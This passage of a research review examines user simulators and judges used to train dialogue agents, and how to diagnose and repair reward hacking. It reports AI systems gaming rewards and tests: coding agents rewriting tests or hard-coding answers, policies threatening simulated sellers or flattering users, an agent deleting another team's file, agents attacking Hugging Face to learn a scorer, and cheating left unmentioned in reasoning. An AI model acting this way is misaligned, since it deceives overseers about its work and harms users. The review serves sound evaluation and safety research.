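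Most general-purpose simulators therefore made the tasks too easy. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people, but up to 77.8% with simulated customers. *MIMESIS* reports a wider gap, with success rates of 82% to 84% when frontier models played the customer. It gives the same 63.6% for people but names GPT-5.5 as the agent, whereas Zhou and colleagues' participants talked to GPT-5.2. If *MIMESIS* reused the earlier human figure, a better agent could account for part of its gap.

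How generously the simulated customers rated the agent depended on the question. GPT-5.1 gave much higher scores than people did for willingness to use the agent again, but slightly lower scores for whether it had completed the task. Subtracting the same constant from all of GPT-5.1's scores would therefore make some of them less accurate.

### What the database check misses

Zhou and colleagues' participants also filled in a survey after each of 495 conversations. Their answers often didn't match τ-bench's rule-based reward, which is 1 or 0 depending on the final state of the database. Participants judged the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that earned 0, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that earned 1. Their ratings of efficiency, human-likeness and overall quality were almost the same whether the reward was 0 or 1.

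Not all of this disagreement comes from errors in the reward. A customer cannot see the database and may believe that a change went through when it didn't. The reward also counts a correct refusal as a success, while a customer may not. The reward was 1 in 81% of cases where participants reported that a clearly explained policy had prevented the agent from helping. Separately, later audits found faulty tasks and rewards in this version of τ-bench.

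Even so, the reward evidently captures little of what people value in a conversation. LOGIGEN's agents trained on a reward of this kind. If their gains survived a change of simulator, that would show that they change the right records, but not that customers find them efficient or would want to use them again.

### How far to trust an index of realism

The User-Sim Index weights its six parts equally, although some matter more to a policy than others. Its score for communication style counts dashes, which are unlikely to affect how an airline agent handles a booking. The index also measures how often users complain, but not whether they complain about actual mistakes. A simulator that objected to good answers and accepted bad ones could match the human complaint rate exactly and still train a policy to give bad answers.

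Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested such measures by planting ten faults in simulated users, for example by telling them to approve broken work, pursue the wrong goal, stop early or favour a particular agent. A user with the fault and a user without it each replayed a real session in which someone had worked with an AI agent on a product such as a web app. A set of measures detected a fault if at least one measure reliably gave the faulty user a lower score.

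Of four earlier sets of measures, two caught six of the ten faults, one caught five, and one, adapted from the customer service index, caught none. Some combined scores were higher for simulated users that approved broken work, which is the kind of fault a policy in training could exploit. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' own measures caught all ten faults, partly because they also check whether each simulated user keeps the goal, requirements and manner of the person it represents.

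This is a harsh test of the older index, which Zhou and colleagues had built for a different kind of task. The newer measures also had an advantage, because the team that developed them chose the faults. Still, the result is a good reason to treat a high index as a minimum requirement, not as proof that a simulator is safe to train with. The most realistic simulator may also not be the most useful for comparing agents. Of six simulators, the one that ranked agents most accurately was not the one that behaved most like real users.

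It isn't easy to raise the index by describing the missing behaviour in a prompt, either. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%. But hedging rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human rate of 6%, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The agent's success rates also moved further from its success rates with people.

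### Letting people choose between trained assistants

A realistic simulator is useful for training only if it produces a better policy. Suh and colleagues tested this by training several assistants that differed only in the simulated user. All the assistants started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and had the same judges, scoring instructions and training method. The simulators in the main comparison all used the same 14-billion-parameter model. One simulator played a user by following a prompt. A second also role-played but began with a real user's opening message, and a third had personas, such as an impatient user who wants short answers. The researchers fine-tuned a fourth on the users' messages from about 269,000 real conversations with chatbots.

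In a later trial, 283 people wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with help from two anonymous assistants. They saw both replies side by side, chose one, and continued the conversation from there for at least five turns. The trial included the untrained assistant and those trained with either the basic role-playing simulator or the fine-tuned simulator.

| Comparison | Share of choices won by the first assistant | 95% interval |
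|---|---|---|
| Role-playing simulator against no training | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Fine-tuned simulator against no training | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Fine-tuned simulator against role-playing simulator | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Everything else was the same, so the difference between the two trained assistants must come from the simulated user or from chance variation between training runs. Participants often called the role-play-trained assistant's writing thorough but stiff and full of bullet points. They described the other assistant's writing as more personal and attentive to the conversation, although some found it too long.

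A trial like this cannot cover every variant, so the researchers compared all the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real user requests, each with a checklist of requirements. The untrained assistant met 51.1% of the requirements. Training with the basic role-playing simulator raised that to 53.6%, real opening messages to 56.6%, personas to 57.7% and the fine-tuned simulator to 61.5%. Personas may have added nothing of their own, since the assistant trained with them beat the one trained with real opening messages in 51.0% of direct comparisons, well within the 2.8-point margin of error.

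A larger simulator helped much more if it had learned from real users. The assistant trained with a fine-tuned simulator of 32 billion parameters beat the one trained with the 14-billion version in 56.8% of comparisons. Suh and colleagues report no significant gain from larger role-playing simulators, though there may have been a small gain with one newer model. The assistant trained with its 32-billion version beat the one trained with its 14-billion version 53.3% of the time, with a margin of error of 2.7 points. The assistant trained with the largest role-playing simulator still lost to the one trained with the 14-billion fine-tuned simulator.

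WildBench may favour the fine-tuned simulator slightly, because its requests come from the same collection of conversations that the simulator was trained on, although the two sets don't overlap. The trial with people avoids this problem, but it covered only writing tasks. On WildBench, the fine-tuned simulator's advantage was largest in creative writing and not significant in mathematics or coding. No participant in the trial had a whole conversation with one assistant, so it could miss habits that matter only over many turns. Choices between two replies also reflect what people like at that moment, which may include flattery.

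### Whether the cheap test predicts the expensive one

Suh and colleagues also tested every assistant with every simulator, so the cross-simulator results can be compared with people's choices. The scores below are judge ratings out of 100. The last simulator was fine-tuned on a later set of conversations and was not used to train any assistant.

| Assistant trained with | Tested with basic role-playing user | Tested with fine-tuned user | Tested with held-out fine-tuned user |
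|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 68.5 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| Basic role-playing | 88.5 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| Role-playing, real opening message | 87.6 | 78.2 | 74.7 |
| Role-playing, personas | 87.6 | 80.3 | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 88.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 |

With the basic role-playing user, the assistant trained with a role-playing simulator and the one trained with a fine-tuned simulator scored about the same, 88.5 and 88.7. With the held-out fine-tuned user, they scored 73.0 and 82.8. People also preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator, in 57.3% of choices. When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, the assistant trained with role-playing and real opening messages fell further behind at later turns, but with a role-playing user the gap stayed about the same. A cross-simulator test should therefore include long conversations and a simulator of a different kind.

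Suh and colleagues conclude that cross-simulator evaluation can serve as a practical substitute for testing with people. It correctly identified the better of the two trained assistants, but it also gave the role-play-trained assistant a 12-point lead over the untrained one, when people saw no difference between those two. The human trial included only three assistants, so the evidence that the two methods agree is weak.

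The judges may explain the false lead. The cross-simulator scores apparently came from the same judges as the training reward, so a habit that those judges overrate would raise the score whichever model played the user. On WildBench, where three other models judged, the role-play-trained assistant beat the untrained one in only 55.4% of comparisons, closer to the human result. To test for errors in both the simulator and the judge, a developer has to change both.

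### A procedure for a training run

None of these studies tested a complete procedure, but together they suggest one. The thresholds in it are matters of judgement.

Before training, the developer should set aside:

- at least two user simulators, one from a different model family and, if possible, one fine-tuned on what real users wrote
- a judge from another model family, even if the training reward is a coded check
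- user profiles and tasks that do not appear in training, including difficult users and long conversations
- human conversations that nobody uses to build or adjust the simulators

The developer should set aside one simulator and one group of tasks until the final test. If the developer keeps choosing settings by their results on a held-out simulator, the policy gradually adapts to that simulator even though it never trains with it.

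The starting policy needs a score on all of these tests, because every later result will be compared with it. This is also the time to audit the training judge for exposure, and to compare the simulated users with people on the behaviour the reward depends on. That might be how often the seller walks out of a negotiation, or how often a pupil accepts a wrong answer from a tutor.

During training, the developer can save the policy every 50 to 100 steps and test each saved version with both the training simulator and a held-out one. A single test at the end might have revealed the decline of LOGIGEN's low-temperature agent, but the developer would still have needed the versions saved from steps 600 to 700 to restore the better agent. Each test needs enough conversations to distinguish a decline from noise. With 400 conversations per test and a success rate of about 75%, the difference between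 two versions has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a fall of less than 6 points could easily be chance. Using the same tasks each time reduces the noise.

| Training reward | Held-out simulators | People | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Scores rise | Not yet tested | Continue, but treat the gain as provisional |
| Rises | Scores stay level | Not yet tested | Pause, because further training is probably improving only the simulated reward |
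| Rises | Scores fall in two tests in a row | Not yet tested | Stop and return to the version before the fall |
| Rises | Some rise and others fall | Not yet tested | Pause and find out which simulators behave more like people |
| Rises | Scores rise | No preference for the trained policy | Do not release it, and check the judge |

Some findings should stop a run regardless of average scores, such as a growing share of threats or false claims, or worse results for one group of users. If a planner starts using one strategy almost all the time, someone should read its conversations before training continues.

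The developer also needs to repeat the comparison between simulated users and people with later versions of the policy, because training can lead to conversations that, as Suh and colleagues point out, are missing from the simulator's own training data. If the comparison gets worse, the developer has to repair the simulator before relying on its rewards again.

The trial with people can be much smaller than the simulated tests. Zhou and colleagues recommend having people complete a subset of tasks that covers every domain and both easy and hard cases, then checking whether the main conclusions hold. Smaller effects require larger trials. If people truly prefer the new policy 58% of the time, about 300 independent choices give an 80% chance of detecting that preference at the usual 5% significance level, but if they prefer it 53% of the time, the same chance requires about 2,200. Several choices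 by one participant provide less information than the same number by different people.

Rare harms need a separate search because an ordinary trial can miss them. If 2% of users are as susceptible as those in Williams and colleagues' experiment, a trial with 283 people would include only about six of them. Even if 300 conversations contained no harmful replies, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. A developer with reason to worry about a particular group should test the policy on simulated members of that group before release and monitor real conversations closely afterward.

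## Telling simulator exploitation from overfitting and specification gaming

Simulator exploitation, overfitting and specification gaming can each make a trained policy do better in its own simulation but not elsewhere. The developer can't tell from this result alone which fault to repair.

- The judge accepts bad work. For example, a tutoring policy gives a wrong explanation in a confident tone, and the judge marks it correct.
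- The simulated user rewards what real users would not, as when a simulated seller lowers the price after an insult that would end a real negotiation. A policy that profits from this is exploiting the simulator.
- The policy has fitted a narrow range of users. If every simulated pupil is a talkative beginner, the policy may learn to teach talkative beginners well and gain nothing with quiet or advanced pupils. This is overfitting.

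An overfitted policy has learned something true about some real people, while a policy that exploits the simulator has learned something about a language model, so the two problems need different fixes. Training with more varied pupils would help an overfitted tutor, but a thousand new sellers would not help a negotiator that exploits its simulator if the same model plays them all and gives in every time.

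*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) introduces one task with a faulty judge and another with faulty users. In the first, a model has to link two words, such as "deep" and "nowhere", through a chain of common phrases, and list possible objections to each link. The judge reads the objections along with the chain, so the model can raise its score by leaving objections out. In the second, users ask whether a delusional idea is true, for example that new streetlights are watching them. Summaries of past conversations show which users trust AI uncritically, and the model earns its reward by agreeing with those users.

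The researchers also calculated a true reward for each task. For the word chains, it combined a score for the chain without the commentary and a score for honest self-criticism. For the delusions, it applied the same sensible criteria to all users. When they optimised the model's instructions for the proxy reward, the true reward generally fell. A developer with a real product has no true reward to check, so they have to locate the fault by replacing parts of the simulation.

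### A two-by-two test

The developer tests both the starting policy and the trained policy under four combinations of judge and simulator, using either the training version or a new version of each. The new simulator should play the same user profiles as the old one, so that only the model behind the user changes. A fifth test keeps the training judge and simulator but uses new kinds of user.

These invented scores show how many points the trained policy gains over the starting policy in each test.

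| Fault | Same simulator, same judge | Same simulator, new judge | New simulator, same judge | New simulator, new judge | Fifth test: new users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts bad work | +20 | +2 | +18 | +1 | +19 |
| Simulated user rewards what real users would not | +20 | +18 | +3 | +2 | +18 |
| Policy fits a narrow range of users | +20 | +18 | +17 | +16 | +3 |
| No fault | +20 | +18 | +17 | +16 | +17 |

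When the judge is faulty, changing the judge removes 17 or 18 points of the gain, and changing the simulator removes only 1 or 2. When the simulated user is faulty, changing the simulator removes much more of the gain than changing the judge does. The overfitted policy passes all four main tests because they use the same users it has fitted, so only the fifth test reveals the problem. A developer who changes the simulator and the user profiles together cannot tell overfitting from simulator exploitation.

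A new judge can score the conversations that the developer has already saved, so changing the judge takes little compute. The same model can even serve as the new judge if it sees different information. In Biddulph and Carroll's word task, hiding the commentary from it would be enough. Changing the simulator requires new conversations, which add noise. Comparing two gains involves four scores, so the noise adds up. If each score comes from 400 conversations and success rates are about 70%, a difference of less than 9 percentage points between the gains could easily be due to chance.

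If the new judge and simulator share the old ones' tendencies, the policy will gain in every test without getting any better with people. The "no fault" row therefore means only that the tests found no fault. For example, Suh and colleagues' role-play-trained assistant kept a 12-point lead with a held-out simulator, although people saw no improvement.

Some exploits need both a compliant user and a careless judge. When a customer service agent announces a refund it never made, the simulated customer may thank it and the judge may take the thanks as proof. Replacing either the user or the judge stops this exploit, so the gain might be 20 points with neither replaced, 3 with only the user replaced, 3 with only the judge replaced, and 2 with both replaced. The two single replacements then appear to remove 34 points in total, although replacing both removes only 18. Two separate faults worth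 10 points each would instead give gains of 20, 10, 10 and 0, and the single replacements would together remove the same 20 points as replacing both. Repairing only the user or the judge would stop the false refund, but the other would remain open to a different exploit.

The new judge may also apply a different standard. If it penalizes threats even when the seller accepts the deal, the gain falls and the old judge appears to have been wrong, even though it correctly reported a deal. Whether this counts as an error in the old judge depends on whether the designer cares how the policy gets its deals.

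If the new simulated user seldom agrees with anyone, no policy has much room to improve, and a trained policy's small gain can look like simulator exploitation. The developer can check for this by running a much stronger model through the same tests. If that model also scores barely above the starting policy, the new simulator is too hard or too insensitive to show whether exploitation occurred. In systems such as RLVER, where one model both plays the user and produces the score, the developer also has to use the old model to score conversations in which it did not play the user, which differs slightly from how it scored the policy in training.

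### Loopholes in coded environments

Agents found loopholes in hand-coded environments long before language models simulated users. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of a stated objective while missing its intent. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind published a well-known collection of cases in 2020. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes 26 surprising results from AI research, many of which are examples of specification gaming.

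The most famous case is an agent that researchers at OpenAI trained in 2016 to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, using the game's score as the reward. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would reflect finishing the race. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon to hit three targets that kept reappearing, while catching fire and ramming other boats. It did not finish the race, but it scored about 20% more on average than human players.

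Dharna and colleagues separate flaws in the reward from flaws in the environment, because a reward flaw usually calls for a new reward and an environment flaw for a change to the environment. Experiments with the video game StarCraft II had both. Researchers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units and their shields, which regrow, so the agents learned to let the shields recover and damage them again instead of destroying the units. The environment flaw appeared in other experiments, where agents left the area in which the training software controlled them, and the game's fairly competent built-in AI took over the fighting.

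The researchers solved the second problem by changing what happened at the boundary. If they had penalised the agents for the handover instead, Dharna and colleagues would have classed the same behaviour as a flaw in the reward. So even in code, where a fault lies depends partly on the repair the designer chooses.

### Coding agents that cheat

The most important cases of specification gaming today involve coding agents. An agent that has to make a program pass its tests can rewrite the tests or hard-code the expected answers. It can also look up the answer. NIST, the US standards body, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves an evaluation task with information it was not supposed to have.

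Current cheating rates vary widely between models. The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists, for 20 models, the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The share was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The highest was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). This range is much larger than the uncertainty in the figures, but small differences in rank mean little. For example, Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1% has a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

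Besides test tampering, these Gray Swan figures include cases where an agent reaches a goal in a way that undermines it or crosses a boundary it should respect. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store of build files, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

Whether an agent cheats depends on its situation as well as its model. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

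The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it tested on hacking tasks tried to cheat at least some of the time, with no clear trend as models became more capable. The institute thinks the details of each model's training matter more than its capability. But all these tests measure finished models, so they cannot show which reward, if any, taught a model to cheat.

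### What a simulated user changes

Both kinds of system have a proxy that differs from the designer's aim and a training process that selects whatever scores well on it. Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking sorts cases by what the policy exploits: surface features such as length, shortcuts in reasoning, what the judge fails to notice, or the tools and tests around the task. A simulated user is hard to place in this scheme because its messages are both part of the environment and part of what the judge reads.

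The boat exploited a rule of its game, and anyone who studied how the targets reappeared could have worked out that circling would score well. A simulated seller gives in to threats because of a tendency in the language model, not a line of code, so a developer can find this weakness only by trying threats and counting how often they work.

Loopholes in code are also more often all-or-nothing. An agent that tampers with nine of ten failing tests still fails the tenth. A simulated user's weakness usually comes in degrees, so a slightly firmer demand may bring a slightly lower price, and training can increase the pressure gradually. Williams and colleagues' therapy policies seem to have become harmful this way. Both patterns have exceptions. The StarCraft agents could exploit the shields to varying degrees, and the phrase "Thought process:" worked on Zhao and colleagues' judge almost like a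 password.

An exact loophole is easier to close, but agents may still find others. An agent playing *Pokémon Red* earned a reward for every new screen, so it stayed in the first town watching animated water and flowers. It moved on after its developer raised the threshold for what counted as new. In a game of hide-and-seek, hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away with it forever. After the researchers enclosed the playing area and penalised leaving it, seekers learned to ride on top of boxes to get over the hiders' defences.

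A developer who has patched a coded rule can repeat the old exploit and confirm that it fails. A simulated user has no single rule to patch, and an instruction that changes one behavior can distort another. For example, when Zhou and colleagues made a simulated customer less polite, it began to hedge more.

Neither kind of exploit requires the policy to understand its scorer, because the policy only has to repeat actions that were rewarded. The boat agent had no concept of a race, and a planner that picks from eight strategies cannot represent a judge. Language models can also exploit a reward without writing about it in their reasoning. After ordinary reinforcement learning on the delusions task, Biddulph and Carroll's model rarely explained why it agreed with some users and corrected others. They had deliberately chosen exploits that need no written reasoning, but AISI also found that models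 often cheated on hacking tasks without mentioning it.

Some agents do try to understand the scorer. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the scorer worked, not stealing the answers. Developers can look for such behaviour in logs, but a planner that has drifted towards flattery leaves no comparable trace, so a lack of suspicious reasoning in its logs is weak evidence that it is safe.

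The two kinds of exploit also tend to harm different people after deployment. When a coding agent rewrites a test, the person harmed is usually the one who asked for the work, and they have a reason to complain. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. A language model labelled 45 of them as test tampering, and rated about 79% of all the reports as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe. The reports are unverified, and they leave out people who did not notice a problem or did not post about it.

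Complaints are less likely to reveal faults in dialogue planners than in coding agents. If a negotiating planner threatens sellers and they give in, the buyer who runs it gets a lower price and has no reason to report a fault. Someone harmed by an emotional support planner may be pleased with the conversation and not complain.

### A learned game between the two

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent inside a neural network that had learned to imitate a scene from the video game *Doom*. Monsters threw fireballs across a room, and the agent had to dodge them. Its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100. The score was exact, as in CoastRunners, but the environment was a learned model with its own quirks, like a simulated user.

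The researchers recorded 10,000 rounds of random play and trained the network to predict what would happen next. Then they trained a very small controller, with 1,088 parameters, to survive as long as possible in the network's version of the game. In early experiments, the controller found ways to move that stopped the monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed, neither of which is possible in the real game. The controller could also read the network's internal state, which probably made these tricks easier to find. A dialogue policy, by contrast, normally sees only the simulated user's words.

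Ha and Schmidhuber then varied the temperature, and so the randomness, of the network's predictions and tested each controller in the real game.

| Temperature in training | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The controllers trained at the two lowest temperatures survived almost to the end of the learned game but did no better in the real game than random play, which scored 210. The controller trained at a temperature of 1.15 scored lower than they did in training but more than five times as high in the real game. At 1.30, the learned game was so difficult that the controller learned less from it.

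At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters never fired whatever the controller did, so it had no reason to learn dodging. This is not really a case of exploitation. A simulated user can fail in the same way. A seller who accepts every offer gives a buyer no reason to learn either threats or bargaining. The two-by-two test would give the same pattern for this failure as for exploitation, since in both cases the gain disappears with a new simulator. Someone would have to read the conversations to tell whether the policy has learned a bad habit or nothing.

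LOGIGEN's customer service agents also transferred better after training with a more random user. But randomness helps only if the model already gives the right reaction some probability. If a simulated seller has a 5% chance of walking out after a threat at temperature 1, a low temperature practically removes that chance, and returning to temperature 1 restores it. If the model almost never has sellers walk out, a higher temperature mostly makes them behave strangely. More randomness can therefore make simulated people less predictable without correcting a general tendency to comply.

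Ha and Schmidhuber could compare temperatures by playing 100 rounds of the real game with each controller, an advantage that developers of dialogue systems lack. To choose a temperature for a simulated patient this way, a developer would need many conversations between each trained policy and real patients.

### Whether planners are gaming a specification

Huang and colleagues call their planners' preference bias "a form of reward hacking" in their introduction, and write in their conclusion that the bias towards inappropriate strategies "manifests as specification gaming". These descriptions are consistent if the two terms are synonyms, as Dharna and colleagues treat them. But calling the problem specification gaming suggests that the designer should rewrite the objective, while calling it a bias inherited from the simulator suggests replacing the simulated user.

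The experiment with harmful strategies is the strongest case for the term "specification gaming". The reward was for deals and donations, and the planners got more of them while using more threats and shaming, which nobody who designed such a system would have wanted. The researchers put the threats on the list, which makes the behaviour less of a discovery, but the definition does not require a policy to invent its actions. The boat agent also used only the controls it had.

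The term "specification gaming" fits the ordinary strategies poorly. A planner that nearly always gives suggestions misses the intent of its objective only if suggestions serve people worse, which the study could not test. Some of the prompted planners were also strongly biased without any training on a reward, so they cannot have been gaming one. In the role-swap experiment, planners' preferences changed when a different model played the user, even though the task and its stated goal stayed the same, so "bias inherited from the simulator" describes that result better.

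"Inherited" is also inexact, because a planner learns what the simulated user yields to rather than copying that user's preferences. The speaking model and the judge may contribute to the bias too.

Whether the threats count as simulator exploitation or specification gaming depends on what real sellers would do. If they would walk out, the planner has exploited the simulator, and a more realistic simulated seller would remove the reward for threatening. If enough of them would give in, the fault lies in an objective that counts only the deal, and the planner would learn to threaten even in a perfect simulator.

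## Repairing the simulator, the judge and the training

After locating a fault, a developer can repair the simulated user, the judge or the reward formula, or leave the fault in place and limit how far training exploits it. Most published repairs make a known exploit rarer, but only some of the experiments then train a policy against the repaired part, which is when a new exploit would appear.

### Training the simulated user on better data

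In their work on calibrated training, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter simulator to predict the user's next message from the conversation so far and the correct answer. They then trained a small assistant, Gemma-3-4B, with either this calibrated simulator or the same model only prompted to act as a user. BLEU, the score for the editing task, measures how closely the final document matches a target document's wording.

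| Training | Document editing (BLEU) | Mathematics tutoring (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 82.3% |
| Fixed conversations, no simulator | 33.8 | 85.0% |
| Prompted simulator | 26.1 | 89.3% |
| Calibrated simulator | 34.6 | 91.5% |

Training with the prompted simulator made the assistant worse at editing than it was before training. The reward was the BLEU score, so a lenient judge cannot explain the decline. The assistant had probably learned habits that worked with the prompted simulator but failed with the test user. In tutoring, the difference in results between the two simulators was no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

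The simulator was calibrated on conversations in which a larger model, Qwen3-235B, played the user, although the paper describes calibration as aligning the simulator with people. Qwen3-235B also played the user in the tests, so the calibrated simulator had learned to imitate the test user. The same model judged the mathematics answers. The result supports the theory that a simulator should match the users the policy will meet, but here a language model stood in for those users. Suh and colleagues' trial is better evidence about people because people took part in it, and they preferred the assistant trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages.

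A simulator fine-tuned on real messages learns common phrases at the expense of rare ones. *DIAL* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2025) adds an adversarial stage to correct this. The stage starts from a Llama-3.3-70B model fine-tuned on 160,000 real sessions with Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, where most of the researchers work. Each adversarial round has four steps.

1. The simulator generates sessions, and a smaller model learns to tell them from real ones. After each user message, this classifier estimates the probability $p$ that the session is real.
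2. Each simulated message gets a score equal to the change it causes in $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A message that lowers $p$ from 80% to 50% scores −1.39.
3. The simulator writes eight alternatives to each of the two lowest-scoring messages.
4. The simulator trains on pairs of messages, learning to prefer the one that makes the session look more real. The next round starts with a new classifier.

A simulator trained for long against one classifier would learn to exploit that classifier's errors. Zhu and colleagues argue that their short rounds prevent this, but the rounds only limit it, because the pairs in each round still contain the current classifier's errors.

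The researchers compared how often each of 14 versions of the chatbot failed with simulated and with real users. The correlation was 0.53 before the adversarial rounds, 0.82 after two and 0.78 after three. These figures are uncertain because there were only 14 versions. The 95% interval runs from about 0 to 0.83 before the adversarial rounds and from 0.51 to 0.94 after two. Llama-3.3-70B with only a prompt reached 0.63. When team members compared a real session with a simulated one, they picked the real one 67% of the time before the adversarial rounds and 55% after three, where guessing would give 50%.

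The simulator was still easier to detect in longer conversations. After three rounds, the classifier's verdicts correlated with the truth at 0.06 after the first user message and 0.34 after the tenth. This matters for a policy that learns over many turns. Zhu and colleagues did not train a policy with the simulator, so nobody knows whether a policy could exploit its remaining quirks.

Adding human data also cannot help a simulator learn reactions that the data do not contain. If recorded buyers almost never threaten sellers, a simulator can match the recordings closely and still give in to every threat. A developer worried about a particular tactic has to collect human reactions to it. Adding personas is no substitute, since personas did not reduce preference bias in Huang and colleagues' planners.

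### Rewarding the simulator for passing as human

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, use the classic test of imitation as a training reward. Their method, Turing-RL, shows a judge a user's earlier messages and two replies, one from that user and one from the simulator. The judge gives a rating $s$ from 1 to 7 for which reply the person wrote. A 1 is a confident vote for the real reply, a 4 means that the judge cannot tell, and a 7 is a confident vote for the simulated one. The reward is

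$$\frac{\min(s,5)-1}{6}$$

A rating of 4 earns 0.5, and the reward is capped at 0.67 for any rating from 5 to 7. The researchers added the cap because in early runs the simulator learned to write replies that the judge rated as more human than the real ones. The cap reduces that incentive but doesn't remove it, because a 5 still earns more than a 4.

The researchers also asked 360 people to pick the real reply. In chatbot conversations, they chose the simulator's reply 57% of the time (interval 52% to 62%). A perfect imitation would score 50%, so the simulator seems to have overshot slightly. The version fine-tuned only on real replies scored 49%. Turing-RL did help on Reddit comments, where it raised the figure from 41% to 50%.

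A simulated user can exploit the judge that trained it, just as a policy can exploit its simulated user. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Their judge compares every reply with one that a person wrote, which RLVER's emotion score never does. This offers some protection, but the judge that accepted "Thought process:" had also been given the correct answer. The reward scores each reply separately, so it cannot detect a simulated user that sounds human in every message but gives in too easily over ten turns.

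### Replacing the simulator's judge with a likelihood

Another way to train a simulator is to reward it for assigning high probability to what a person actually said next. Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, compared this reward with one from a judge. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 11,118 everyday conversations between two people. The judge, a model of the same size, gave each generated reply up to 2 points, depending on how well it matched the meaning of the real reply and covered its information. Two annotators then chose between generated and real replies without knowing which was which.

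| Training | Mean log-probability of real replies | Annotators preferred the generated reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge, with written reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |
| Likelihood | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Likelihood, with written reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The judge's scores rose throughout training, to about 1.4 without reasoning and 1.8 with it. The model had learned to write long, over-accommodating replies full of needless affirmations. These replies covered the right content but didn't sound like anyone in the data, and reasoning made this worse.

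With the likelihood objective, reasoning helped. If $x$ is the conversation, $y$ the real reply and $z$ the model's reasoning, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log p_\theta(y\mid x,z)]\;\le\;\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The left side is a lower bound on the quantity of interest, so raising it is safe. Its gradient has two parts. One makes the real reply more probable given the reasoning. The other reinforces reasoning that made the real reply more probable than the average attempt did. Padding does not raise the score, because the model is scored on a person's words instead of its own, and any probability it gives to one reply has to come from the others.

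The first column favours the likelihood method, which was trained on that measure. The annotators' choices are more independent, but they come from only two annotators and 100 samples. The Turing-RL paper later reported that its reward beat a likelihood reward. But its version of the likelihood method omitted the first part of the gradient, and only a language model judged the comparison, so the result does not settle which objective is better.

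Likelihood is a suitable objective for a simulator, which is meant to behave like the people in the data, but it is less suitable for the policy. A support chatbot trained to maximize likelihood would imitate the recorded supporters, including their mistakes, and the developer would still need some other measure to improve on them.

### Repairing the judge

The easiest repair is to rewrite the judge's instructions until its scores match people's. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports an attempt at this with a judge that rated code quality from 1 to 5. After its instructions were tuned on 15 software directories, the judge gave exactly the human score for 80% of them. With the same instructions, it matched the human score for 51.9% of the full set of 54.

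Part of the drop could be luck, because 12 matches out of 15 are compatible with a true rate from about 52% to 96%. The two figures also measure different things, because engineers had scored only 15 of the 54 directories and a model calibrated on their scores had labelled the other 39. The 51.9% is not a rate of agreement with people, but it is still a good reason to test a judge on cases that nobody used to adjust it.

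Rewriting the scoring rules did not help in Wahi's project. Agreement on the full set fell from 46.3% to 42.6% over four revisions. It rose to 51.9% only when the judge had to write its reasons before its score. This was a small gain, five directories more than the previous version, but the change takes almost no extra effort.

A more targeted repair is to train the judge on examples of the exploit. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write 20,000 worked answers, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments as wrong. They added the fragments to 160,000 ordinary judgments and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the mixture. They then tested the judge on five benchmarks with ten empty answers, none of which appeared in the new training examples.

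| Judge | Average acceptance of empty answers | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Fine-tuned on ordinary judgments | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Fine-tuned with the added fragments | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Ordinary fine-tuning produced most of the improvement, and the fragments closed much of the remaining gap. The fragments did not make the judge too strict, since its agreement with people on normal answers stayed about the same (a kappa of 0.90, compared with 0.91).

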